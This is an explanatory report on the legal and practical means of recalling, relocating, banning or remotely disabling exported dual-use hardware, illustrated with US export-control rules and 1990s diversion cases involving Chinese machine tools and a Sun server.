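# Recalling or disabling dual-use hardware after it has been sold

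## What recall and disablement mean for hardware already sold

Dual-use hardware is equipment with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, aircraft, powerful computers and the chips that train AI models. Governments let companies sell much of it abroad, but they require licences for the more capable items so that officials know who is buying them and why. Officials grant or refuse the licence before the goods leave. If the buyer later moves the equipment to a weapons plant, or the government stops trusting the buyer, officials have to deal with equipment on someone else's premises, usually in another country. They can ask for it back, have it moved, forbid people to use or service it, or, with some kinds of equipment, have it switched off remotely.

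*Part 772*, the glossary of the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), describes dual-use items as those that "have both commercial and military or proliferation applications". Proliferation means the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of missiles. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of these items, administers the regulations. The European Union's definition, as EUR-Lex summarises it, similarly covers items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Both definitions depend on what an item can do, regardless of what its maker intended.

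A five-axis milling machine is one example of dual-use hardware. It cuts metal with a spinning tool, typically moving the tool or the workpiece along three straight lines and around two pivots at the same time, so it can carve a light, strong, curved part out of a solid block. Airliners, bombers and missiles all need such parts. GAO's *Export Controls* (1996), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, describes machine tools, several of them five-axis, from an Ohio plant that had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas sold the tools to a Chinese state company to make parts for passenger jets. Five-axis machines can also cut dies for car body panels and moulds for consumer goods. To switch jobs, the operator mostly needs a different program and a different block of metal.

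The United States decides which milling machines to control largely by their precision. The control list in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers a five-axis machine if at least one axis can repeatedly return to within a set distance of the same point when approaching from the same direction. That distance is 0.9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) for an axis that travels less than a metre, 1.4 micrometres for one that travels one to four metres, and 6 micrometres for anything longer. The stated reasons are national security and, for most of these machines, nuclear proliferation.

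### Licences, diversion and end-use checks

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a named user for a stated use. The exporter's application names the importer, the end user (who may be a different company) and the purpose. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) reports that US officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy decided at the time whether to approve, deny or return each application. If they had doubts but did not want to refuse, they could attach licence conditions, which are duties that come with the permission.

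In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, the US Commerce Department attached conditions to 99 percent of the licences it approved for "countries of concern", a group that included China, India, Israel and Russia. Some conditions were standard, such as a ban on military users. Others were specific to the item. A licence for chipmaking equipment might limit how fine a circuit the buyer could make with it. A licence for a milling machine might require the buyer to keep it at one address, cut only airliner parts on it, and fit a meter that logs its running hours.

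Diversion is sending an item to a user or place, or putting it to a use, that the licence or the law does not allow. The buyer of the milling machine could divert it without a smuggler's help by sending the crates to a different city or selling the machine to a neighbour with a defence contract. The buyer could also keep it at the approved address and use it to cut missile parts, which an inspector who checked only the machine's identity and location would not detect.

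An end-use check is an official visit to see whether exported hardware is where it should be and whether the holder is using it as declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls a visit before the licensing decision a pre-license check, and a visit after delivery a post-shipment verification. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the process. A specialist picks out a risky shipment from trade and licensing records, an officer visits the site, and a supervisor decides the rating. The rating is "favorable" if the user is complying, "unfavorable" if there are signs of diversion or another breach, and "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or the officer could not find it.

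Of 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus, 544 were favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The 94 give an idea of how often a trained officer sent to check a particular transaction cannot reach a conclusion. They are not a guide to exports in general, because BIS aims these visits at shipments that already look risky.

### The measures available after delivery

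A regulator that learns of a diversion, or that no longer trusts the holder, has roughly seven kinds of measure to consider.

- Recall is the physical return of the hardware to its supplier or to the authorities, which is what China agreed to in 1997 for a supercomputer from the US company Sun Microsystems, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Returns Supercomputer, Adopts New Rules in Advance of Summit* (1997).
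- In a supervised relocation the holder moves the hardware to an approved site in the same country, as happened when McDonnell Douglas's machine tools went from a military aircraft plant in Nanchang to an airliner factory in Shanghai.
- Compelled removal at home means that a government orders companies on its own territory to take out equipment they have already installed, the course that several governments have taken with telephone network equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE.
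- A ban on use or dealing leaves the hardware where it is but makes it unlawful for certain people to operate, trade or service it, as with the temporary denial order (a renewable BIS ban on a named party) that has applied to the Iranian airline Mahan Air since 2008, according to the US Justice Department.
- Withdrawal of support ends the parts, repairs, software updates or certification that a machine needs to keep working, which is what happened to Western-built airliners in Russia after 2022.
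- Remote disablement makes a machine stop by a signal from elsewhere, or by refusing a signal that it needs, as when SpaceX cuts off terminals for its Starlink satellite network.
- Seizure means that officers take the hardware under a court's authority, as with a Boeing 747 cargo plane, once Mahan Air's, that the United States obtained from Argentina.

Recall, removal and seizure take the hardware away from its holder. After a relocation, the holder or a sister company still has it. A ban on dealing may leave the hardware running as before, but with legal risk for everyone involved with it. The measures can also combine; for instance, a ban on dealing is often the legal reason a manufacturer withdraws support.

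*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, which sets out the Act's definitions, uses "recall" in a wider sense. It covers any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. That definition may suit software, where returning a copy and disabling it have much the same effect. But returning a ten-tonne machine requires a crane, a ship and an export declaration, while disabling it requires access to its controller.

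### What every measure needs

For any measure to work, the regulator must know where the hardware is and have authority over someone who can act. Either the holder must also cooperate, or the machine must still depend on something outside itself. The milling machine example shows how a measure fails when any of these conditions is missing.

If the factory has quietly resold the milling machine, a recall order goes to a company that no longer has it, and a court cannot send officers to an unknown address. Remote disablement also becomes harder. The maker may be able to reach every machine of that model, but unless it knows the serial number of the one in the missile plant, it has to switch off its honest customers' machines as well. A ban on a named company can be issued with only the company's name, but somebody still has to spot the machine before anyone can enforce the ban.

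Sellers can be wrong about where their hardware ends up. *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that Sun Microsystems understood its supercomputer was going to a scientific institute near Beijing, but US officials traced it to a military research facility 800 miles from the capital. Checks after delivery have historically covered only a small part of the trade. GAO counted 428 checks against 7,680 licences for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, or about 6 percent, and in 62 of the checks rated favorable the agents had not seen the item. Commerce objected that GAO expected more of these checks than they were meant to deliver. Knowing where hardware is also does not show how it is being used. GAO later reported that when US agencies were deciding on the McDonnell Douglas licences in 1994, some officials pointed out that a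 meter might record how long a machine had run but not what it had made.

Even if BIS knows exactly where a machine is, it may have no authority over anyone who can get to it. If the machine is in a foreign factory, the factory is under the jurisdiction of that country's courts, and the American exporter, which BIS does regulate, may have no access to it. GAO noted that Commerce's special agents, who can make arrests and execute warrants in the United States, could not even conduct investigations while abroad on end-use checks, and could carry out the checks only if the host government and the company let them in. The holder may also not know that it has any duties. Of 25 companies that GAO visited in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, only 5 had a copy of the licence conditions, because Commerce left it to the exporter to pass them on and did not require it to do so in writing.

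A court order also has limited force abroad. A US court ordered the forfeiture of the Boeing 747 on 3 May 2023, but Argentina did not hand the plane over until 11 February 2024, according to the official statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Former Iranian-Owned Boeing Aircraft Successfully Returned to the United States*. The Justice Department said several US agencies worked with the Argentine authorities on the "difficult logistics" of the transfer.

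Even if BIS knows where a machine is and the exporter and maker want to help, they can do little if the factory's owner refuses and the machine needs nothing from outside. Older machine tools come close to being this self-sufficient. The ones that went to China were between 9 and 26 years old, and US government experts told GAO that such tools have long useful lives and that owners can easily upgrade them with new electronics and software. American and foreign firms were already offering that service in China. If the maker had refused to send parts, the factory would have had some trouble, but it might simply have gone to another supplier.

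Some hardware needs continuing supplies or services after it is sold. A satellite terminal is of little use without its network, so the operator can disable it almost immediately. An airliner can fly for some time after its manufacturer stops sending parts, but its owner has to find parts, and someone to certify the repairs, elsewhere. Some proposed AI chips would stop working when their digital permits expired. This dependence helps a regulator only if it can reach whoever supplies what the hardware needs. It may not be able to stop a firm in a third country from selling the owner the same part.

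Holders sometimes cooperate without being cut off from anything. In 1997, a US State Department spokesman said China's government considered the purchase of the Sun computer legal but had agreed to return it. In the machine-tool case, a senior Commerce official told GAO that the buyer's written promises about end use had given Washington the leverage to insist that the equipment be moved. A seizure relies on another government's cooperation instead of the holder's. This suits aircraft, which land in other countries, but not milling machines bolted to a factory floor. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Aircraft Used by Nicolás Maduro Moros* records that the United States seized a Dassault Falcon 900EX in the Dominican Republic that had been used by Venezuela's president.

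### A regulator's order and a company's own choice

People who write about "kill switches" often leave out who decided to use them. A regulator's order is legally binding on the people it covers, and anyone who disobeys risks a penalty. A manufacturer relies on its contracts and its technical control of the product, and it may act for reasons unrelated to export control, such as theft, an unpaid bill, bad publicity, or its own view of how customers should behave. Many of the reported cases are company decisions. For example, SpaceX chose where some Starlink terminals in Ukraine would connect, and some machine-tool makers build in a lock that stops a machine after someone moves it.

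If the maker of the milling machine shuts it down after a theft, that is good evidence that the shutdown works, but not that BIS could have ordered it or that the maker would have cooperated if the holder had been a valued customer with a service contract. Conversely, a regulator may have ample legal power over a maker that never built any means of stopping its machines.

A maker's decision is not always easy to separate from a regulator's order. Once a government forbids the supply of parts, a maker that refuses to sell them is obeying an order, even if the customer hears it from the company. The Justice Department treated the fitting of a US brake assembly, flight displays and flight management computers to a Dassault Falcon 2000EX as violations of export-control and sanctions law, although the aircraft was already in Venezuelan hands. A regulator can also shape the hardware before it ships.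 The 1994 licences for the McDonnell Douglas tools required usage meters, and password protection on some of the equipment. Neither feature would have let officials in Washington stop a machine. But if the licences had required the company to fit a remote lock and use it on the Commerce Department's instruction, the company would have been carrying out a regulator's order when it turned a machine off.

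## What export-control law lets a regulator order after shipment

Under US export-control rules, BIS has its strongest powers over a machine that is still on its way to the buyer. Once the buyer has installed it abroad, BIS can forbid people to use, sell or repair it, and officers can sometimes seize it. But no rule expressly allows BIS to make a foreign owner send it back.

### From the ship to the factory floor

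Suppose the five-axis milling machine is at sea when BIS learns that the buyer lied about its purpose. Under section 758.8 of the EAR, *Return or unloading of cargo*, BIS's Office of Export Enforcement can order the carrier to bring the shipment back to the United States, unload it for inspection, or leave it in bonded custody at a port on the way. "Carrier" includes the ship's owner, charterer, agent and master, and anyone else in control of the vessel, aircraft or vehicle, whether in the United States or abroad.

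An older version of *Return or unloading of cargo at direction of BIS*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, applied only to exports from the United States and required officials to have reasonable grounds to believe that a violation had occurred or would occur. The current text, which dates from 2020, drops both limits and covers re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. In theory, BIS could order a Chinese haulage firm to turn back while moving a machine between two cities for its owner. A shipping line that calls at American ports has good reason to obey such an order, but a local haulier may not. Once the machine has been delivered, BIS no longer has a carrier it can order to return it.

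BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice under section 750.8 of its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, and it does not have to show that anyone broke the rules. BIS (2011) explained in a rule that it could also revoke a licence to prevent transactions in which the United States might later have an interest, including a foreign-policy interest. Revocation binds the licensee and anyone else who relies on the licence, but it mainly affects future shipments. If a licence covers ten milling machines and six have arrived, revocation stops the other four. The six were exported lawfully, and section 750.8 provides for the return of goods only while they are en route.

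If an applicant obtained a licence with a false statement, the EAR treat that licence as void from the day BIS issued it. The export was therefore unlicensed from the start, and the machine is the subject of a violation even though it is already in the buyer's factory.

Licence conditions can bind people long after delivery. The licensee must now give the conditions in writing to the parties they apply to, which addresses one of the weaknesses GAO found in 2004. Breaking a condition violates General Prohibition Nine, one of the ten in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*. Congress let the Commerce Department impose conditions on foreign persons as well as Americans, so a condition can directly bind a Chinese factory.

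A condition could also require the machine's return. Licences for temporary exports already work much like this, since an exporter must apply for another licence if it decides not to bring the goods home. But BIS has to set such a condition before shipment. It can revise a licence later, but the rules do not make clear whether it could use a revision to demand the return of goods already delivered. Conditions also stop binding the exporter and the foreign buyer if the government relaxes its controls so that the same machine no longer needs a licence.

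### Bans that reach an installed machine

General Prohibition Ten (GP10) is the rule that most restricts what a foreign factory can do with hardware it already has. Anyone who knows that a violation has occurred in connection with an item subject to the EAR may not sell, buy, finance, store, transport, use or service that item. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred. The ban applies to people of any nationality, wherever the item is.

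If the factory has resold the milling machine to a missile plant in breach of the licence, the plant may not run it and a technician may not repair it. Read literally, the EAR also bar the plant from storing it or throwing it away. The EAR's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* lets anyone report the violation and ask BIS for permission to keep dealing with the item. A person who wants to return an unlawfully exported item to the United States needs only to notify the director of the Office of Export Enforcement. The rules therefore make return easier than the alternatives but do not require it.

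GP10 applies only when there is a violation. It does not cover a factory that bought the machine lawfully and has kept every promise, even if relations between the United States and the factory's government have since deteriorated.

When the United States ended its comprehensive embargo on Libya on 29 April 2004, the country still had illegally exported American items, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the "installed base". General Prohibition Ten (GP10) would have kept companies from servicing any of them. BIS did not try to get the equipment back. It let companies work on the less sensitive items without a licence if they reported within 90 days what they knew about how the items had reached Libya. For the rest, companies had to apply for a licence, with favourable treatment for civil uses and a general policy of denial for military and police uses. Anyone who had taken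 part in the original illegal export could not use the arrangement.

A temporary denial order applies to a named party instead of a particular machine. Under the eCFR's *Temporary denials*, BIS asks the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for the order and must show that it is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. The Assistant Secretary can grant it without hearing the other side. A violation can count as imminent if it is either soon or likely, so BIS does not need to know when it would happen. An order lasts up to 180 days. BIS can seek any number of renewals, each for up to a year if there is a pattern of apparent violations. An appeal does not suspend the order.

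The standard terms of a denial order forbid anyone to install, maintain, repair, modify or test any item subject to the EAR that has left or will leave the United States and that the denied party owns, possesses or controls. This ban covers an installed milling machine even if it arrived lawfully, as long as BIS can show that its owner is likely to commit some violation. The same terms also forbid anyone to acquire such items from the denied party. Unless BIS made an exception, a maker would need its permission to buy a machine back, so an order meant to put pressure on the owner could delay a recall.

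### Seizure and forfeiture

Seizure is the only one of these powers that physically takes the machine away. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* provisions for export controls, Commerce officers may detain or seize controlled items, and the government can then seek forfeiture, which transfers ownership to the United States. Under an older law, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Wars, War Materials, and Neutrality*, the Treasury Secretary, or someone the President authorises, may seize goods that people are exporting illegally, intend to export illegally or have already exported illegally. The Commerce Secretary's power under that law does not cover goods already exported. Congress extended the law to those goods in 1953, and President Eisenhower gave the Attorney General the wider power in 1960.

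The 2018 statute does not restrict Commerce's officers in this way, but it allows them to investigate abroad only "consistent with applicable law". They therefore usually have to wait until the item enters the United States or a country whose government will help.

### Whether BIS could order a machine back

The text of U.S. export-control law mostly supports the view that regulators have no general power to recall delivered goods from a foreign holder. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Secretary sixteen powers and duties, such as requiring licences, imposing conditions and seizing goods. Recall is not among them, but the last item allows "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act, provided other law does not prohibit it. The Act also lets the Secretary issue orders, and failing to do something an order requires is a violation under the Export Administration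 Regulations (EAR).

A lawyer for BIS could argue that these clauses together allow an order to return a machine, at least after a violation. The owner's lawyer would reply that Congress named each drastic power and would hardly have left this one to a catch-all phrase. The Act mainly regulates exports, re-exports, transfers and the activities of Americans, and an owner who only keeps a machine is doing none of these. The owner's objection seems stronger if the machine arrived lawfully and the owner has broken no condition. Congress also exempted most functions under the Act from the usual procedures for challenging agency decisions in court, so the dispute might be hard to bring before an American judge.

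Even if BIS won the argument, it would still have to make a foreign owner obey. Its order would carry the same threats as its bans: fines, loss of access to American goods and, for wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison for an individual. A regulator can use those threats to bargain for the machine's return or relocation. It can also press the American supplier, which is within its jurisdiction, to stop servicing the machine. Lawmakers can create more specific powers for particular kinds of equipment. Several governments did so when they ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, and bills pending in Congress would do so for AI chips.

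### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, Lichtenbaum (2025) writes that BIS originally applied GP10 mostly to companies that had reported their own violations. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who formerly ran export administration at the Commerce Department, says this changed in 2022, when BIS began publishing a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of US rules. The list notified the whole industry of probable violations, so companies could no longer easily plead ignorance.

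*Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which BIS issued on 13 May 2025, applied the same method to AI chips. BIS named three processors from the Chinese company Huawei, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and warned that using them could break American law. BIS had not licensed these chips to anyone. It claimed jurisdiction under rules that extend US controls to some foreign products made with American technology. BIS reasoned that Chinese designers had probably used American software, or that the factories had used equipment derived from American technology, or both. It therefore saw a high probability that someone had needed a US licence to send the design files to the factory or to send the finished chips back. Without that licence, the chips were probably the product of a violation, and GP10 would cover anyone who used them.

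BIS's guidance on Ascend chips made no exception for those already running in data centres. An operator who had installed one a year earlier would still be using it, and so could face fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. BIS advised companies to ask their suppliers whether the necessary licences existed, and promised not to act against anyone who obtained a chip only to test what it could do. It did not order anyone to hand over or destroy a chip, and it presumed violations without making a finding about any particular one.

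Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials went further in talks with industry. They said a company would be servicing an Ascend chip if it supplied updates for software that supported the chip's use on the computer containing it. They also said a company could face enforcement for exporting a component that someone else would build into a server with an Ascend chip. Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis for these positions unclear, because the company supplying the update or component is arguably not using or servicing the chip itself. If BIS is right about software updates, it can use GP10 to cut off software support for hardware it cannot physically reach, provided the supplier fears American penalties.

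BIS's first announcement of the guidance referred to using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world", but BIS later changed the wording (Li, 2025). After the change, China's commerce ministry still demanded that Washington "correct its wrongdoing" (CGTN, *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance*, 2025). Two days later, a ministry spokesperson warned that anyone who implemented the US restrictions, or helped to enforce them, risked breaking Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*, 2025).

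China's commerce ministry later used a related power in a different dispute. On 2 May 2026 it issued its first prohibition order under 2021 rules against the foreign reach of other countries' laws. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order forbids people and companies in China, including foreign nationals and foreign companies' subsidiaries, to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries. Under a similar order about hardware, an American manufacturer's Shanghai subsidiary could break US law by repairing a machine and Chinese law by refusing to repair it because of the US restriction.

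### The European Union and Japan

Under the EU's Regulation 2021/821, member states' authorities grant export licences and may annul, suspend, modify or revoke them. They can also attach conditions and require an end-use statement from the buyer. Unlike GP10, the regulation does not forbid a foreign owner to use a wrongly exported machine. It does restrict technical assistance, including repair and maintenance, when the item may be for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo. A German manufacturer might therefore have to stop servicing a milling machine in a missile plant, though the plant would break no EU rule by running it.

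Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act relies heavily on conditions that the minister can attach to an export permission. The minister can change these conditions later, but they must be the minimum necessary. If an exporter ships without permission, the government can ban it from exporting for up to three years. Both the conditions and the penalties apply mainly to the Japanese exporter, which has to get any promises about use or relocation from its customer. Neither the EU nor the Japanese law expressly empowers officials to order a foreign owner to return delivered goods.

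### Obstacles in the owner's country

A government can pass laws about conduct abroad, though other governments may object. But its officers generally cannot enforce those laws on another state's territory without that state's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this principle in the *Lotus* case in 1927.

The factory also owns the machine. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court confirmed that this covers movable goods as well as land. The government does not normally owe compensation for a lawful forfeiture. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Court held that even an innocent co-owner of a forfeited car had no right to it. So the owner's claim would be strongest when the machine was bought lawfully and used as agreed, which is also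 when BIS's powers are weakest. It is less certain that a foreign owner could bring such a claim in an American court over property abroad. The owner could more easily sue the manufacturer's local subsidiary in the owner's own country.

A customer could sue a manufacturer that promised ten years of service and then stopped. The manufacturer would be in breach of the sales contract unless the contract or the governing law excused it. An American court would probably accept a US government order as an excuse, but a Chinese court might not. If a prohibition order applied, China's 2021 rules would let the customer seek damages from a company that had obeyed the foreign law. Export-control clauses in the contract can reduce the risk, but they help less when local law overrides them.

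An engineer who disables a machine remotely also risks prosecution. Many countries make it an offence to interfere with someone else's computer without authorisation, and the controller of a modern milling machine is a computer. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the engineer could commit an offence by deliberately impairing the controller without consent from someone entitled to give it. Article 286 of China's Criminal Law covers interference that stops a computer system from working normally and has serious consequences. The sentence is up to five years in prison, or longer in especially serious cases. The American computer-crime statute exempts lawfully authorised law-enforcement and intelligence work, but that exemption would not protect the engineer in a Chinese court.

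A remote lock would be much easier to defend if the buyer had agreed to it in advance. Requiring the machine to get a new permit every month may also be easier to defend than shutting it down by command, because the manufacturer only has to withhold the next permit. The manufacturer would still have to explain to its customer, and perhaps to a judge, why the machine had stopped.

### The Galaxy Note 7 recall

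Samsung's 2016 recall of the Galaxy Note 7 suggests what a recall can achieve when most of these obstacles are absent. Some of the phones' batteries overheated and caught fire. Samsung began an exchange programme on 2 September, two weeks after the phone went on sale, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a formal recall on 15 September. Some of the replacement phones also caught fire. On 13 October the commission expanded the recall to every Note 7 sold in the United States, about 1.9 million phones, and Samsung offered a refund or a different phone. The commission can order a manufacturer to offer a remedy for a dangerous product, but Samsung cooperated. Nobody had to force owners to give up their phones, although the Transportation Department banned them from aircraft.

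By 9 December, Samsung said, owners had returned more than 93 percent of the American phones, leaving up to about 130,000 unreturned. The company announced an update that would stop the remaining phones from charging and from working as mobile devices, and the phone networks would distribute it from 19 December. Verizon at first declined because customers with no other phone might be unable to make an emergency call, but it later sent the update. In January 2017 Samsung put the worldwide return rate at about 96 percent of roughly three million phones, so about 120,000 had not come back despite a well-publicised fire risk, a full refund and months of effort.

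Owners of Samsung's Note 7 had little reason to keep a phone that might catch fire, and they could easily get another. The owner of a diverted milling machine wants to keep it because it works, and BIS would probably refuse a licence for a replacement. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also had authority over Samsung's American business, and the networks that sent the update operated in the same country as the phones. BIS may have authority over the machine's manufacturer but none over a local internet provider or the company that would have to crate the machine and take it to a port.

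## Diverted machine tools and supercomputers in China and Russia, 1994–1999

In the second half of the 1990s, US officials tried to recover or move American hardware that had ended up at military sites in China and Russia. China let McDonnell Douglas take six machine tools out of a military aircraft plant and agreed to send back a computer from a military institute. Russia refused to return computers from two nuclear weapons laboratories, though it eventually moved most of them to a civilian centre. Years later, US authorities fined every manufacturer involved, but the fines did not bring any hardware back.

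### The machine tools in Nanchang

In 1992 McDonnell Douglas agreed to build 40 airliners in China with the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC), a state company that bought equipment for both military and civil aviation. The programme was reportedly worth about $1 billion. In February 1994 McDonnell Douglas sold CATIC surplus machine tools from a plant it was closing in Columbus, Ohio. It valued the tools at about $5 million. During negotiations over the tools, CATIC wrote that the outcome would have "a big influence" on the airliner programme.

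McDonnell Douglas applied in May 1994 to export 32 tools. According to GAO's 1996 report, 19 of them needed individual licences. They included ten five-axis machines and a hydraulic stretch press, which forms sheet metal over a mould into large pieces such as fuselage sections. The company told officials that CATIC would put the tools in a new machining centre in Beijing and use them only for the airliners and related work. Construction of the centre was due to start that October.

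The Navy, the Air Force, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Intelligence Agency objected strongly or recommended refusal. The intelligence agency thought the tools could make far more parts than 40 airliners required, leaving China with spare capacity for military work. In July the press reported that China would build only 20 of the airliners. In August McDonnell Douglas assured the Defense Department that it had a firm contract for 40, although in May it had agreed in principle to change that contract.

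Commerce officials considered the risk low because McDonnell Douglas staff would work at the Beijing centre for at least four years, the tools were old, and China could buy similar or better ones elsewhere. The objecting agencies dropped their objections once they had added conditions to the licences. Several defence officials told GAO that the licences would probably have been approved anyway, so conditions were the best they could get.

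Commerce issued the licences on 14 September 1994 with 14 conditions. CATIC could not let military or nuclear users have the tools, or resell or transfer them without US approval. McDonnell Douglas could inspect them wherever they were, and had to report quarterly for two years after installation. If the Beijing centre was not ready when the tools arrived, CATIC had to store them all in one place. The day before Commerce issued the licences, the US embassy had cabled that CATIC had not yet decided where to build the centre. Commerce could not show GAO any record of how it had dealt with this warning, and defence officials said they had never received the cable.

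McDonnell Douglas shipped 15 of the 19 tools between November 1994 and February 1995. The other four, gantry profilers, which are large machines that cut long parts such as wing spars, stayed with a supplier in New York. On 24 March 1995 the company took the inventory that the licences required and found nine tools at two places in the port of Tianjin and six at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighters, cruise missiles and motorcycles. The six at Nanchang were the stretch press, a five-axis machine, three three-axis machines and a coordinate measuring machine, which checks the dimensions of finished parts.

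The company reported this to the government in writing on 4 April. Six weeks after learning of the diversion, Commerce suspended the licences for the four gantry profilers and told McDonnell Douglas that the exported tools should go to a single warehouse in Tianjin. But the six tools stayed in Nanchang, and on 1 August McDonnell Douglas asked permission to leave them there to make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles.

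Three weeks later, company representatives visited Nanchang and found the stretch press uncrated inside a new building designed for it. They saw no doorway big enough for the press, so the plant had apparently put up the walls around it. The building had no electricity, and the press was not working. In September a Nanchang vice-president apologised in writing, saying the plant had expected the US government to approve a second-hand press and had wanted to save time. US embassy staff did not check in person because China objected to post-shipment verification. The US government therefore relied on what McDonnell Douglas told it about the Nanchang tools, and the company had just applied to leave them there.

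Commerce refused that application on 28 September, partly because it feared Nanchang would use the tools for military programmes. In October the company proposed moving everything to the Shanghai Aviation Industrial Corporation, which was to assemble the airliners and already had 14 Americans working there. The agencies did not approve the move until 6 February 1996. They had wanted to be sure the Shanghai plant was acceptable, and a three-week government shutdown had delayed them. By the time they approved it, five of the six tools had gone to Shanghai.

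The stretch press took longer to move. Commerce allowed 120 days and later added another 60. The last pieces arrived on 5 August 1996. The Shanghai plant already had two stretch presses and no plans to use a third. According to GAO, the whole relocation took about 17 months from the first report of the diversion.

GAO concluded that Nanchang had not misused the tools before they left, because the company's inspection had caught the diversion in time. China's government has denied any military purpose and described the tools as worn second-hand equipment for the airliner programme. GAO's inspectors saw the stretch press in Shanghai that August, but most of the other tools were still in crates. Conditions such as daily readings of usage meters would apply only after the plant had installed the machines.

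Commerce's Office of Export Enforcement opened an investigation on 7 November 1995, after the Defense Department formally requested one. GAO called this a delay of six months, although the dates in its own chronology show seven. A senior enforcement official said there had been no hurry because licensing staff could deal with the problem by suspending or changing the licences. Commerce also said it did not want to lose McDonnell Douglas's cooperation. That concern was reasonable because the company had found the tools and was arranging to move them, but the company was also a suspect.

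Later that month the enforcement office in Los Angeles recommended a temporary denial order against CATIC. Headquarters refused, saying that the evidence was insufficient and that such orders are meant to prevent imminent violations, not punish past ones. According to the U.S. Commerce Department's *McDonnell Douglas Fined for Violating Export Control Laws* (2001), a group of Chinese state-owned companies and their American affiliates received a $1.32 million penalty and a denial of export privileges in May 2001. In November McDonnell Douglas, by then part of Boeing, agreed to pay $2.12 million to settle charges that it had made false statements about who would use the tools and how, and had broken licence conditions. The payment was the maximum penalty for the alleged violations and came more than five years after the last tool had reached Shanghai.

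Commerce was unusually well placed to insist on the relocation. The licences had required an inspection, so it learned of the diversion less than seven weeks after the last shipment. CATIC had made written promises about how it would use the tools, and it presumably wanted the airliner programme to continue. Commerce could also block the export of the four gantry profilers that CATIC had bought, which were still in New York. Even so, the tools spent most of a year at a plant that was not supposed to have them.

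### The Sun server in Changsha

The other two cases involved high-performance computers, which weapons designers can use to simulate explosions and missile flight. US rules in the 1990s measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. A good desktop computer in 1997 ran at about 300 MTOPS. From January 1996 an American company could sell a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in China or Russia without a licence. The company needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or worked on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

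The seller had to decide which kind of buyer it had. GAO reported in 1998 that some industry and government officials thought computer companies lacked the information to do this, particularly in China. The change also reduced the number of sales that officials saw in advance. Commerce approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997.

In February 1997 Sun Microsystems exported an Enterprise server to China through a Hong Kong reseller, Automated Systems. The server was a 14-processor E5000, according to China Economic Review's *Sun settles over server sale*. The reseller did not need a licence to buy it, The Christian Science Monitor reported. In June US officials traced the machine to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a military institute with courses on missile and rocket development. A sale to the institute would have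 needed a licence. The Commerce Department later charged Sun's Hong Kong subsidiary with causing a false statement to be made to investigators. The statement, made at the end of March, described the server's purpose as "city electricity".

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright raised the matter with China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, in June. On 12 September a State Department spokesman, James Foley, said that China regarded the purchase as legal but was "sensitive to our concerns". China had asked for permission to return the server, and Foley expected it to reach its American supplier within a month, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. China had agreed to a recall about three months after Albright's approach and seven months after the export. It is less clear whether the server arrived, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed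 Exports* (2003), which sets out the charges and penalties, does not mention its return.

William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told The New York Times that the incident "shows that the system works", because existing safeguards had detected the diversion. The Washington Examiner's *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* (1997) replied that officials had looked for the computer only because congressional committees asked them to, and that the administration had expressed no concern about such diversions before then.

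The reply seems closer to the truth. Officials traced the server within a few months once they looked for it, and they quickly got China's agreement. But the sale had not gone through licensing, and China did not allow American inspections after delivery, so routine safeguards probably would not have prompted the search. American companies exported 77 high-performance computers to China between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences. Finding one of them at a military institute does not show how many others were diverted.

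The case ended in December 2003, nearly seven years after the export. Sun and two subsidiaries agreed to pay $291,000, and Automated Systems paid another $22,000. The settlement also covered two servers that Sun had sold to the Egyptian army, breaches of licence conditions, and a falsified end-user certificate that the company had submitted in response to a subpoena. BIS also imposed a one-year denial of Sun's export privileges but suspended it.

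### The computers at Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16

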